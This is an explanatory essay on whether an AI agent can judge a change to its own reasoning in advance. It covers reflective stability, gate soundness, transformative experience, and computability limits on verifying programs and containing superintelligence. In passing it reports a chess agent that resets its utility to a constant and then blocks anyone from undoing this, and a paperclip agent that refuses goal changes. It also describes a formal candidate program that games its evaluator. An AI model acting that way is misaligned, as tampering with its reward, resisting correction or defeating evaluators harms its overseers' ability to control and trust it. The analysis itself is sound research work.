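# Judging a self-modification in advance, and verifying programs without running them

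## What it means to judge a change to one's own reasoning

In the theory of artificial intelligence, self-modification is a change that an agent makes, or approves, to the program or parameters that produce its decisions. A software agent does this when it rewrites part of its source code, and a person does something close to it when he takes a drug that alters his desires. The central difficulty is that the agent has to judge the change with the same reasoning that the change will alter. Mistakes matter more when the process repeats. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) pointed out that an AI improving itself might have to make a million changes to its code in sequence without any of them being catastrophic.

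In the usual illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he now thinks murder is bad and expects that he would commit murders after taking it. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, extends this reasoning to machines. An agent that always takes the action it expects to yield the most paperclips will normally refuse a rewrite that would make it stop wanting paperclips, because it expects fewer paperclips to result.

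Those who tell the story usually specify that Gandhi knows what the pill will do. In the Arbital version, he refuses if he "knows that this is what the pill does". Yudkowsky and colleagues write of a pill "that he knows" will have this effect, and when they apply the example to machines, they require that the AI "can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) again has Gandhi refuse "because he knows" what his later self would do.

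If Gandhi does not know what a pill does, his preference that nobody be murdered is not enough to decide whether to take it. That preference ranks outcomes, so he can use it to rank pills only once he has some view of which outcomes they lead to. He could study the pill's chemistry, give it to someone else first, estimate the odds of its possible effects, or swallow it and see what happens. The argument for refusing the murder pill gives him no reason to choose one of these over another. Arbital acknowledges this limit when it distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having the skill to keep them. An agent that cannot tell which rewrites lead to which outcomes may want to preserve its preferences and still fail, or may become too cautious to change itself at all.

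*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the condition a mathematical form. In one of its models, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy (the complete rule for choosing actions) that it will follow from the next step on. The agent starts with policy π₁, and πₜ is the policy in force at step t. A "realistic" prediction of the future draws the action at step t from πₜ, and so accounts for every change made up to then, while an "ignorant" prediction still draws it from π₁. If Gandhi predicted ignorantly, he would see no objection to the murder pill, because he would expect to behave afterwards exactly as he does today.

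They conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will do and scores the future with its current utility function, which assigns a value to each course of events. To show why foresight alone is not enough, they describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that resets its own utility to a constant 1. The agent has then succeeded perfectly by its new standard, and it only needs to stop anyone from undoing the command.

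This model assumes that the agent has the knowledge Gandhi lacks when the pill has no label. Each name in it comes with a policy attached, and a realistic prediction is correct by definition, so the agent never has to work out what the program it is about to install will do. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They ask whether any procedure that always finishes could evaluate outcomes, whereas Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can.

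### Programs, specifications and gates

A program is a finite sequence of instructions that a machine can carry out. Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program, for instance a model's stored parameters together with the code that runs them. An input is whatever the program receives, such as a question, a list or a description of its surroundings. Given an input, a program may return an output or run forever and return nothing.

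Consider a deliberately small agent. It receives a list of plans, each with a cost, picks the cheapest and carries it out. Its present routine compares every plan with every other, which takes 499,500 comparisons on a list of 1,000 plans. A programmer offers it a replacement that walks down the list once, keeps hold of the cheapest plan met so far, and needs only 999. If the agent installs the replacement, the agent that picks plans from then on is its successor. (The word also covers a new agent that an old one builds.)

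A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. The plan-picker's specification might be that, given any non-empty list of plans with numerical costs, it returns a plan from that list such that no other plan on it costs less. Meeting this specification is a semantic property of a routine, meaning that it depends only on which outputs the routine returns for which inputs. Two routines with very different code that always return the same plans therefore share all their semantic properties. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, contrasts these with structural properties, such as whether the description of a machine has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by reading the description. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding non-trivial semantic properties of arbitrary programs,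 but it does not apply to structural ones. He argues that safety is a semantic property because it concerns what a system does. Speed is not, at least under this definition, because the faster routine's advantage does not depend on which plans it returns.

A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. In current practice it may be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer, or a reward model (a trained model that scores outputs). A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that fails the requirement, and complete if it never rejects a change that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone because, as Moser and colleagues note, a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) therefore defines success over a long run of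 proposals by two conditions. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. The sum of the δₙ must be finite, so that cumulative risk stays bounded, and the sum of the TPRₙ must be infinite, so that improvement never stops. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe soundness without using the word. They imagine an engineer who admits he has no idea whether his aeroplane will fly by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium, but assures people that the design is very safe. On their account, this assurance deserves trust only if it comes from a procedure that would not have approved an unsafe design.

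However, soundness is relative to a requirement, and a gate does not test the requirement itself. The paperclip agent could have a flawless gate that approves only the changes that serve its desire for paperclips. Yudkowsky observes that a self-improving system would probably correct its own weakness at poker without being told to, since a better reasoner plays better, but that nothing similar would correct its desire for paperclips.

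### What there is to know about a changed program

Before the plan-picker installs the faster routine, someone might want to know exactly which plan it would return for every possible list. That is a lot to ask, and often more than anybody needs. Suppose two plans tie for the lowest cost, 4. The old routine returns whichever comes later in the list, while the new one returns the earlier. A programmer who overlooked this difference would predict the wrong plan. She could still be certain that no plan on the list had a lower cost than the one returned, because all the outputs share that property.

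Judging whether the change is better in expectation requires probabilities and a standard of value as well as facts about the routine. The faster routine is probably worth having if the lists run to thousands of plans and time is short. But if the lists never hold more than three plans, it saves a single comparison, and the small chance of an error during installation may outweigh that. A routine that returned the second-cheapest plan on one list in a million would violate the specification, but might still be better on average if it were fast enough.

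Gandhi's knowledge of the murder pill is of the shared-property kind, and rather coarse. In the version described in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010), the pill makes murder seem acceptable and leaves his other values unchanged. Gandhi cannot say whom he would kill after taking it, when, or whether he would find an occasion. He refuses because he does not want a future self that does things he now finds unacceptable, and he can decide this without predicting any particular act.

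Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, is the standard example of the same gap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves, because a program that played only the moves they could supply would have played no better than they did. They were still justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards winning positions, which is knowledge in expectation. Yudkowsky and colleagues make a different claim, that nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win the match, but an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

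Strictly speaking, what a program searches for is not a semantic property either, since two programs that work differently inside could return identical moves. This affects how reassuring the example is. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that nobody could verify safe behaviour in every situation for a general intelligence working on problems its engineers never foresaw. They would verify what the system is trying to do instead. That gives weaker assurance than a proof about outputs, because a system could search for harmless actions and misjudge which actions are harmless.

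### Ways of finding out

One can analyse a program by reading its text and reasoning about it, without running it. Analysis can cover all inputs at once. For example, a short proof establishes, for every possible list, that the one-pass routine never returns a plan when the list contains a cheaper one.

An agent can test a change to its reasoning by running a changed copy of itself. The original stays as it was, so it can assess the results by the standards it already has. A programmer does something similar when she runs a new routine on a separate machine, feeds it a few thousand lists and compares the results with those of the old routine. She learns the exact outputs, but only for the lists she tried.

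The agent can instead undergo the change by installing the routine and becoming the successor. This makes little difference for the plan-picker, because the faster routine doesn't change its preference for cheap plans. It matters a great deal for Gandhi, who would think murder acceptable once he had taken the murder pill. His satisfaction with the result would therefore be no evidence that the original Gandhi should have agreed to take it.

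Much of the dispute over self-modification comes from confusing these ways of finding out, or the kinds of knowledge they deliver. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on the unpredictability of intelligent systems, cites Rice's theorem and Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the results of some programs can be learned only by running them. Even if this is true of a program, the agent can learn its exact outputs by running a copy, without becoming the program itself. It may also still be possible to know a property that all the outputs share.

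People who favour verification can also draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. A proof that a routine meets its specification doesn't prove that installing it is a good idea, because the specification may leave out something that matters. A plan may seem to need the fewest resources only because whoever listed the options forgot something it requires. Ten thousand successful trials on a copy show that it works on the inputs tested, but a claim about all inputs needs further argument.

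### The positions

There are five views on what it means to judge a change to one's own reasoning. One is that an agent can learn whether the change was good only by living with it, because the old way of thinking cannot stand in for the new. Others disagree, arguing that people can know in advance how a designed program will behave. A designed program is one that somebody built so that a stated property could be shown beforehand, whereas an arbitrary program comes with no assumption about how or why anyone wrote it. Yudkowsky and colleagues hold this second view, and they base their hope of strong guarantees about an agent's motivations on the nearly perfect determinism of computer chips.

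Those who think probabilities suffice hold that the agent doesn't need certainty. On their view, it should accept a change if the expected result, judged by its present standards, is better than the expected result of staying as it is. The rule applies even when the agent doesn't know what the change will do, as with an unlabeled pill.

Another group requires a proof about the successor. Its model is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that this applies even to the utility function, which the machine can rewrite only after proving by its current utility function that the change is useful. Moser and colleagues class such a proof requirement as sound by construction and necessarily incomplete. It is also subject to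 what Gumbau Mezquita calls the dynamic question, whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. That question would apply to the plan-picker as soon as it used its new routine to choose among further rewrites, each listed as a plan with a cost.

The remaining answer is that trials on a copy are enough. Moser and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which runs each of a limited number of candidates for a fixed number of steps and accepts one that scores higher than the present agent. This procedure always finishes, accepts only candidates that score higher, and finds one if the batch contains one. But the score covers only what happens within the step limit, so a candidate that would give the right answer one step later counts the same as one that would never give it.

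## The case that a change of mind must be undergone to be judged

Anyone who thinks an agent can judge a change to its reasoning only by living with it has to explain why analysis beforehand is not enough. One explanation concerns what an agent can know while it is still deciding, and another concerns machines that never stop learning. The most developed explanation comes from philosophers writing about human decisions such as whether to have a child.

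### Predicting one's own decision

A man choosing between X and Y doesn't yet know which he will do, because if he knew, he would have finished choosing. The self-prediction argument extends this to superintelligent machines. Suppose an artificial agent is still weighing X against Y, and regards both as open, when someone shows it a proof that it will do X. The agent answers that it would do Y if later events gave it a reason to, and so it rejects the proof. The people who wrote the proof understand less than the agent does, so if the agent cannot know what it will do, they cannot either. In particular, nobody could ever prove that such a machine will not turn the universe into paperclips.

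Those who make this argument grant that the agent may be a deterministic program, and may even understand a proof that it is one, so they do not rely on a mysterious kind of free will. Such an agent would know that only one of X and Y is possible, but not which. They argue that working out the causes of a decision takes more understanding than the decider has, so a superintelligence might be able to predict a person's choices but not its own. Reading its own source code would not help, because it would have to run the code to learn the result, and running the code is making the decision. They accept that an agent can still know how likely it is to make a particular choice. For example, most people are nearly certain that they will not commit murder tomorrow, although they could.

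Some agents defy prediction by design, but this doesn't show that every change of mind must be undergone to be judged. For example, a deterministic program can take in a prediction of its next action and do the opposite, so every prediction it receives is wrong. (Computability theory uses a similar construction to show that no general method can predict all programs.) But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to stop making them because it is told that it will continue.

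Some agents can also foresee what they will do. Suppose a programmer adds a line that makes the agent print "hahaha" whenever someone types "tickle". An agent that reads its own code can tell how it would respond, and it would be odd for it to protest that it hasn't decided yet. Defenders of the argument reply that this is a reflex, like shivering in the cold, and not a decision. They say the same of an agent whose code binds it to keep its promises, even though such an agent could do well in negotiations by showing its code to the other side. This reply makes their claim true by definition, because it doesn't count anything the agent foresees as a decision. But whoever has to approve a rewrite wants to know what the agent will do, whether or not the agent experiences it as a choice.

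Another reply is to give the agent its own program without telling it whose program it is. If the agent can establish that the program reliably protects human beings, it has established this about itself, and it will realise this once it is told that the program is its own. Similarly, an oncologist who finds a tumour on a scan can still read the scan after learning that it shows his own head. However, a program may behave differently once it has learned something about itself, so the result carries over only if the proof also covers runs in which the agent knows the program is its own. A proof that covers every input meets this condition, since that information is one of the inputs.

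The agent also does not have to accept a proof about its decision while the decision is still open. One could convince it that it will not do X by showing that X is a terrible idea by its own standards. It would then accept the proof and reject X at about the same time and for the same reasons. Defenders answer that almost any action could become reasonable in some circumstances, and that the agent does not know what circumstances lie ahead. This is a fair objection to a flat prediction that the agent will never do X, but not to a conditional prediction. For example, suppose an agent with an order for 100 trillion paperclips reads its own code and learns that it will keep making them unless doing so would harm a person. It cannot tell when it will stop, or whether it ever will, but it knows that it will stop if the only iron left nearby is in somebody's blood.

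Rewrites are often more ordinary than this. An agent that factors whole numbers by trying one divisor after another could read that routine, see that it would take far too long on large numbers, and replace it with the much faster number field sieve. It need not know which factors either routine would return for a given number. Those who make the self-prediction argument accept that an agent can foresee aspects of its behaviour in this way. They can still claim that an agent cannot know a decision in full detail before making it. That is plausible, but it is much less than they set out to show, since a chess program can be proved to make only legal moves even if nobody can guess its next one.

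The argument also bears on successors only indirectly. An agent considering a rewrite wants to foresee the decisions of the program it would install, and it is not in the middle of making those decisions. The claim about limited understanding still applies if the successor would be cleverer than the agent, in which case the agent would have real difficulty predicting particular choices. Deep Blue's programmers had the same difficulty predicting its moves.

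### Learning from inputs nobody has seen

Some people who believe that nobody could keep an advanced AI under control base their argument on learning. Suppose a machine keeps learning from what it observes so that it can cope with new surroundings. To predict its later behavior, its present code would first have to predict what code it will learn from inputs it has not yet received. If it could predict those inputs, there would be little point in learning from them. It would then have to predict how the learned code will respond to further inputs, and how those responses will affect the world. Those effects change what the machine's sensors pick up, and therefore what it learns next.

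The effects also influence which of the machine's components last and which get copied. Defenders of the argument regard this as a form of evolution and believe it will overcome any attempt at control. They argue that control can correct only the effects that the machine can measure and model, while selection acts through all of its physical effects. They conclude that a self-modifying learning system cannot guarantee anything about its future decisions.

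An engineer might propose many independent safeguards, so that nothing goes wrong unless they all fail at once. The defenders answer that this works for aircraft software because conditions are fairly stable and the engineers know what they have to protect. A learning machine, they say, keeps changing the thing its safeguards were designed for.

However, it does not follow from "nobody can predict what it will learn" that nobody can guarantee anything about it. That step needs a further premise, which is that foreseeing a property of the later code requires foreseeing the code in detail. The premise fails in simple cases. Suppose the plan-picker from the previous section learns what a plan costs by averaging the prices it has paid for it. If cₙ is the nth price and eₙ is the estimate after paying it, then

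eₙ = eₙ₋₁ + (cₙ − eₙ₋₁)/n.

Nobody knows which prices will come, but if they all lie between 0 and 100, every estimate will too, however many payments there are. This is because each update moves the old estimate towards the new price and never past it.

The defenders allow that the present code might use some shortcut to infer the relevant behaviour of all the code it could become. They doubt that a shortcut exists for machines as complicated as the ones they have in mind, and they ask their opponents to show that the pressures of selection are simple enough to model. But the defenders concluded that a guarantee is impossible, so they must show that no shortcut can exist, and complexity alone does not show this. Whether a given mind can manage a given learning process seems to depend on the mind and the process.

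Their worry about effects in the outside world is harder to answer. The proof about averages concerns a number inside the machine. An estimate between 0 and 100 may still be badly wrong, and a plan that looks cheap may do damage that prices don't reflect. If the machine can also rewrite its averaging rule, the proof would have to cover those rewrites. A guarantee about outside effects depends on assumptions about the world, which may be false.

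Even so, the argument is a poor reason to undergo a change in order to judge it. An agent that installs a new learning routine today does not learn by doing so what the routine will have learned in ten years. Like any outside observer, it has to wait for the inputs.

### Experiences that change the person who judges

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and love it. They assure you that modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens, but they can't explain to a human what being a vampire is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks many important decisions in ordinary life have the same structure, and her argument is about the people who make them.

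Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, distinguishes two ways in which an experience can change someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or her understanding of who she is. Strictly speaking, a transformative experience does both. Having a first child, joining the military, and emigrating can each be one.

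Paul's everyday example of the epistemic kind is breakfast in Thailand. You can have pineapple, which you know and like, or durian, which you have never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits, while others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. She argues that until you taste it, you cannot assign a value to what tasting it would be like for you, and in that sense its utility is "not defined". This hardly matters at breakfast, where you could flip a coin, but it matters a great deal to a man who has been deaf from birth, has built much of his life around the Deaf community, and is deciding whether to have a cochlear implant.

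Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out the argument in steps that come to this:

1. In some decisions, one of the options may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for the person choosing.
2. She cannot know beforehand what that experience would be like.
3. If she does not know what it would be like, she cannot rationally judge how valuable it would be for her.
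4. If she cannot judge this, she cannot rationally choose between the options.
5. So she cannot make these decisions rationally.

In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) limits the argument to people who decide based on what they think the new life would be like. It does not apply to someone who adopts a child because he wants an heir. Paul suggests that everyone else can choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, explains that this discovery must have a value that holds whether the experience turns out to be good or bad.

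Dougherty and his co-authors argue that people can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Most people have never been tortured, but they have no doubt that it would be bad. Suppose thousands of visitors to a funfair have undergone some very rare experience in a closet there, and all of them greatly valued it. A newcomer has excellent reason to expect that she will value it too, even though she has no idea what happens inside. People can also learn by watching others, just as they can see that a dog chasing seagulls on a beach is enjoying itself. Somebody who has hated every intensely salty food she has tried can guess how she will feel about Vegemite.

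They also object that the argument would rule out far too many choices as irrational. If a first date has even a small chance of leading to parenthood, someone who cannot assign a value to parenthood could not rationally accept the date. Almost every decision carries some chance of an experience new to the person making it.

Paul has partly conceded this point. Dougherty and colleagues report that she accepts testimony as good enough in the case of the closet, and that her later work concentrates on high-stakes decisions where people's reactions differ widely. They think this shifts the difficulty to ordinary uncertainty about what will happen, such as not knowing whether a new vampire will relish chicken blood or find it disgusting. Thin or contradictory evidence is a problem for any decision, including one between familiar experiences.

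Pettigrew formalizes the reply in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. Decision theory normally takes a set of acts, a set of possible states of the world, and a utility function u that gives the value of each act A in each state S. Paul argues that the chooser doesn't know her own u. Pettigrew therefore lists the utility functions she might have, u₁ to uₙ, and treats her uncertainty about them as uncertainty about the world. Each state S splits into n finer states of the form "S, and my utility function is uᵢ", and the value of A in such a state is uᵢ(A ∧ S), the value that uᵢ gives to doing A in S. Every value is now defined, and she needs a probability for each uᵢ to calculate an expected value. If 70% of a random sample of people like her assign a high value to being a parent, without other evidence she might be 70% confident that she will too.

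Paul objects that when we decide in this way, we do not "choose in a way that is true to ourselves", because the evidence is all about other people. Pettigrew argues that a chooser would drop the 70% figure if she learned that everyone in the sample had drastically different tastes from hers in every other part of life. This suggests that she was using other people's reactions to find out about herself, not deferring to the majority. Dougherty and colleagues similarly argue that authenticity may require her to aim at satisfying her own preferences, but does not require her to find out about them by imagining the experience.

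In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) still holds that there is a "hole" where the value of the experience would normally go. People ordinarily decide by imagining how they would respond, and here they cannot do so accurately. A would-be parent may know how likely she is to feel a given amount of joy or stress, but not what her life as a parent would be like, which is what she wanted to know. Paul seems to be right about that. But it shows only that the person cannot choose in the way that comes most naturally to her, which is a narrower conclusion than that of the five steps. She may still be able to choose rationally.

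A person may know exactly how her values will change and still not know which values to use in deciding, so better evidence about the outcome does not solve the problem of personal transformation. Pettigrew proposes that she use a weighted sum of the values she has at different times. Suppose someone now rates her life with an adopted child at 3 and her life without one at 7. If she adopts, she will come to rate life with the child at 8, and if she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. Let β be the weight on her present values and 1 − β the weight on her later ones. Adopting then scores 3β + 8(1 − β), or 8 − 5β, while not adopting scores 7, so she should adopt if β is below 0.2 and not if it is above.

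The judgment therefore depends on how much weight to give the values a person might come to have, which Pettigrew leaves open. A left-wing voter may reasonably give little weight to the views of the right-winger he might become. But someone who decides against adoption only because a parent's values are so far from her present ones seems to have made a mistake. Asking which values she would like to have doesn't help, since her answer may change along with her values. Gandhi puts all the weight on his present values when he refuses the murder pill. The rule in Everitt and colleagues' model that an agent scores the future with its current utility function has the same effect. Giving present values all the weight seems right in the case of murder, but much less obviously so in the case of becoming a parent.

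Living through the change does not settle the matter either. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the idea that lawyers and policymakers should defer to people's own judgment of whether a choice has made them better off. They find that this test may give no unique answer for transformative decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. A woman who has a child may be glad she did, but she might have been just as glad had she remained childless. In either case, she would be judging by values that her choice helped to form.

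### What undergoing a change would supply

All three arguments start from a real gap in what someone can know beforehand. Their mistake is the assumption that no judgment is possible until the gap is filled. An agent in the middle of a decision does not know which option it will pick until it finishes, though someone else could find out by running a copy. A learning machine does not know what code it will have later, or what that code will do in the world, until the inputs arrive. In Paul's cases, the person lacks acquaintance with a new kind of life. This is the only one of the three gaps that a person can fill just by undergoing the change, although other people's testimony can tell her a good deal about whether she would value the result.

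A person whose values will change faces a different problem. She may know every relevant fact about her future self and still need a reason to choose between that self's values and her present ones. Undergoing the change replaces her old standard with a new one, but it gives her no reason to think the new one is better.

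## What computability theory proves about predicting programs

People who doubt that an agent can judge a change to its own reasoning without trying it also have a mathematical argument. They often cite theorems from computability theory, which studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. Mathematicians in this field have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs.

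### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in a finite time, whether the program would eventually stop on that input or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists.

To see why, suppose there were one, called H. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if H predicts stopping, and stops if H predicts running forever. If the programmer gives D its own text, D does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about this run and cannot exist.

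In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial semantic property, meaning any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

The proof turns a question about halting into a question about the property. Take the plan-picker's specification, which requires a program to return a cheapest plan from any list. The one-pass routine meets it, and a program that never returns anything does not. Now choose any program e and any input x, and write a new program M that does the following when it receives a list of plans:

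1. It ignores the list and runs e on x.
2. If that run ends, it applies the one-pass routine to the list and returns the result.

If e halts on x, M always reaches the second step and meets the specification. If e does not halt on x, M never returns anything and fails. A programmer can write M without knowing whether e halts on x, so a procedure that could determine whether any given program meets the specification would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

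The same proof works for other properties if a program that has the property replaces the one-pass routine. Some properties, such as never returning an expensive plan, also hold for a program that returns nothing. For these properties, M should end by running a program that lacks the property, so that M lacks it exactly when e halts.

The theorem does not cover questions about how a program runs, such as whether it halts within five steps, which anyone can answer by running it for five steps. It also allows procedures that can confirm only one of the two answers. For example, someone can confirm that a program returns an output for at least one input by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer, but if no such input exists, the search will never end.

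Both theorems are about Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers with unlimited memory. Extending the theorems to every person and machine also requires the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever anyone could work out by following a fixed procedure. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains that nobody can prove this thesis, because it gives a precise meaning to an informal idea. He also defends a physical version, under which no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Quantum computers are consistent with this version because ordinary computers can simulate them, though the simulation may take exponentially longer.

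### Harm, containment and time limits

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reduction to harm. They assume a precise definition of harm to humans and ask for a procedure that decides whether a given program will cause it on a given input. They then describe a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine on an arbitrary input and harms humans if that run ends. Anyone who could decide whether this program is harmful could decide whether the Turing machine halts. They conclude that the containment problem for a superintelligence is uncomputable, because a superintelligence could simulate every Turing machine.

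Their definition of containment is stricter than the word suggests. A machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy must be both sound and complete, so one that never lets the machine act would not count. They also say that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true only if the procedure has to give a verdict on every machine. A procedure that may answer "don't know" could avoid ever calling a harmful machine safe.

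Fox disputes that Rice's theorem applies to containment. He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines, and calls it semantic if whether a machine belongs to the set depends only on the function it computes. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Fox thinks containment is not semantic, because a machine could write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and return the same harmless output as a machine that never wrote it. He believes that intelligence and morality can also depend on speed. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent, and a self-driving bus that has one second to avoid a crash is not acting morally if it deliberates for a minute. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, so a trait that requires speed is not semantic. Fox concludes that it remains open whether anyone could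 decide such traits for every machine.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle these cases by itself, but a small change to the reduction settles many of them. Consider a program that, on an input n characters long, simulates another program e on a fixed input x for n steps. The simulating program returns a harmless answer if e has not halted by then, and a harmful one if it has. It always answers promptly, and it is harmless on every input exactly when e never halts on x. So no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is both prompt and harmless. The same argument covers containment if the simulating program returns a secret instead of a harmful answer and can simulate e without writing down any secrets along the way. Fox warns that a trait may be undecidable even if it is not semantic, and he suspects that this is true of containment.

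Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a similar result for robots that respond within a fixed time and never stop operating, so the difficulty does not depend on programs that hang without answering. For example, a robot car could stand idle while it simulates a Turing machine a few instructions at a time, then start driving through red lights if the machine ever halts. Telling whether this car will always obey traffic rules requires knowing whether the machine halts. The proof requires that idling cannot turn a violation into compliance, and that the robot, or an outside computer connected to it, can carry out the simulation.

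### Whether running the program would help

These theorems apply even to procedures that can run the program for as long as they like. Running a program doesn't always reveal whether it halts, because a program that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next one or never. Nor can running it establish that a property holds for every input, since nobody can try them all. Undecidability therefore gives no advantage to running a program over analysing it, let alone to installing it as an agent's own reasoning. People often take the theorems to show instead that the only way to learn what a program does is to run it. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, two of the people behind the containment result, who wrote that Turing and Church had shown that nobody can ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it.

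A related theorem shows that any predictor that can always tell whether a program will return 1 within T steps must, for some programs, take roughly as long as running them. Suppose a predictor needed at most T/2 steps. One could then write a program that takes a program's text, uses the predictor to check whether that program would return 1 within T steps when given its own text, and returns 1 if the answer is "no" and 0 if it is "yes". Given its own text and a large enough T, this program would finish in time and do the opposite of what was predicted, so no such predictor can exist. But the theorem is about the worst case, and some programs can be predicted much faster than they run. For example, someone who reads a program that counts to a trillion and then returns 1 can predict the output at once.

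Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to finding its state after T steps, so that predicting it takes about as much work as running it. A program that adds 3 to a number a million times is reducible, because adding 3 million once gives the same result. Wolfram studied simple programs such as cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. He concluded that irreducibility is common in nature as well as in computing, but this general thesis has not been proved. People may fail to find a shortcut that exists, and the theorem about predictors does not identify which programs lack one.

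Even if a process is irreducible in detail, some facts about it may be easy to predict. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who predicted the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible processes by building simpler cellular automata that ignore small-scale details. Judging whether a change is safe may require only this coarser knowledge.

Real computers also differ from Turing machines in having limited memory. In principle, this makes halting decidable, since a closed machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, but he objects that the search may take hopelessly long. Even chess has around 10⁴⁴ positions. He adds that, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no algorithm can check a requirement across all possible finite systems at once. He is responding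 to Melo and colleagues, who propose using only machines that are certain to halt. His objections are a good reason not to rely on exhaustive search, but a short proof can sometimes cover more cases than any search could check.

Yampolskiy also gives his own argument, which does not use computability theory. A person who could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

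The argument works only if time is limited, because a person with enough time and paper could carry out a program's instructions by hand and reach every one of its decisions without being clever. It is more plausible as a claim about predicting decisions quickly and without simulation. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. This doesn't follow, because someone who can't predict which action a machine will take can still know that none of the actions available to it is dangerous.

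### A candidate that depends on the gate's verdict

Moser and colleagues use the same methods to study gates. In their simplest model, an agent's true score is 1 if it halts and returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate is a program that always halts, and it should accept a candidate exactly when the candidate scores higher than the present agent. Suppose the present agent scores 0.

The proof uses a candidate that begins by running the gate on itself, then returns 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.) If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Therefore, no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete.

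Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, which they regard as a formal counterpart of an AI system that games its evaluator. The construction also works for other scores, including an agent's average reward in some environment, as long as the score depends only on what the agent computes and some agents score higher than others.

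The candidate returns 0 if the gate it runs accepts it, so that gate could not have gained anything by accepting it. If that gate rejects the candidate, a different gate could accept it and gain a real improvement, because the candidate's score depends only on the first gate's verdict. A sound gate must also miss infinitely many other improvements on the same agent. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could make it both sound and complete by adding them as a list of exceptions. Whether this matters in practice depends on which improvements the gate misses. They may all be programs that nobody would want to propose, since anyone can make endless variants of one odd program by adding useless instructions.

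Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always halts can reliably search for improvements either. Such a searcher receives the present agent and the code of a program that generates proposals, and has to return just one improvement if the generator proposes any. In the proof, the generator proposes one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the present agent. The special candidate runs the searcher on this same generator, then returns 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher does not. If the searcher picks the special candidate, it has picked something that is no improvement. If it picks a copy of the present agent or nothing, it has missed the special candidate, which was an improvement.

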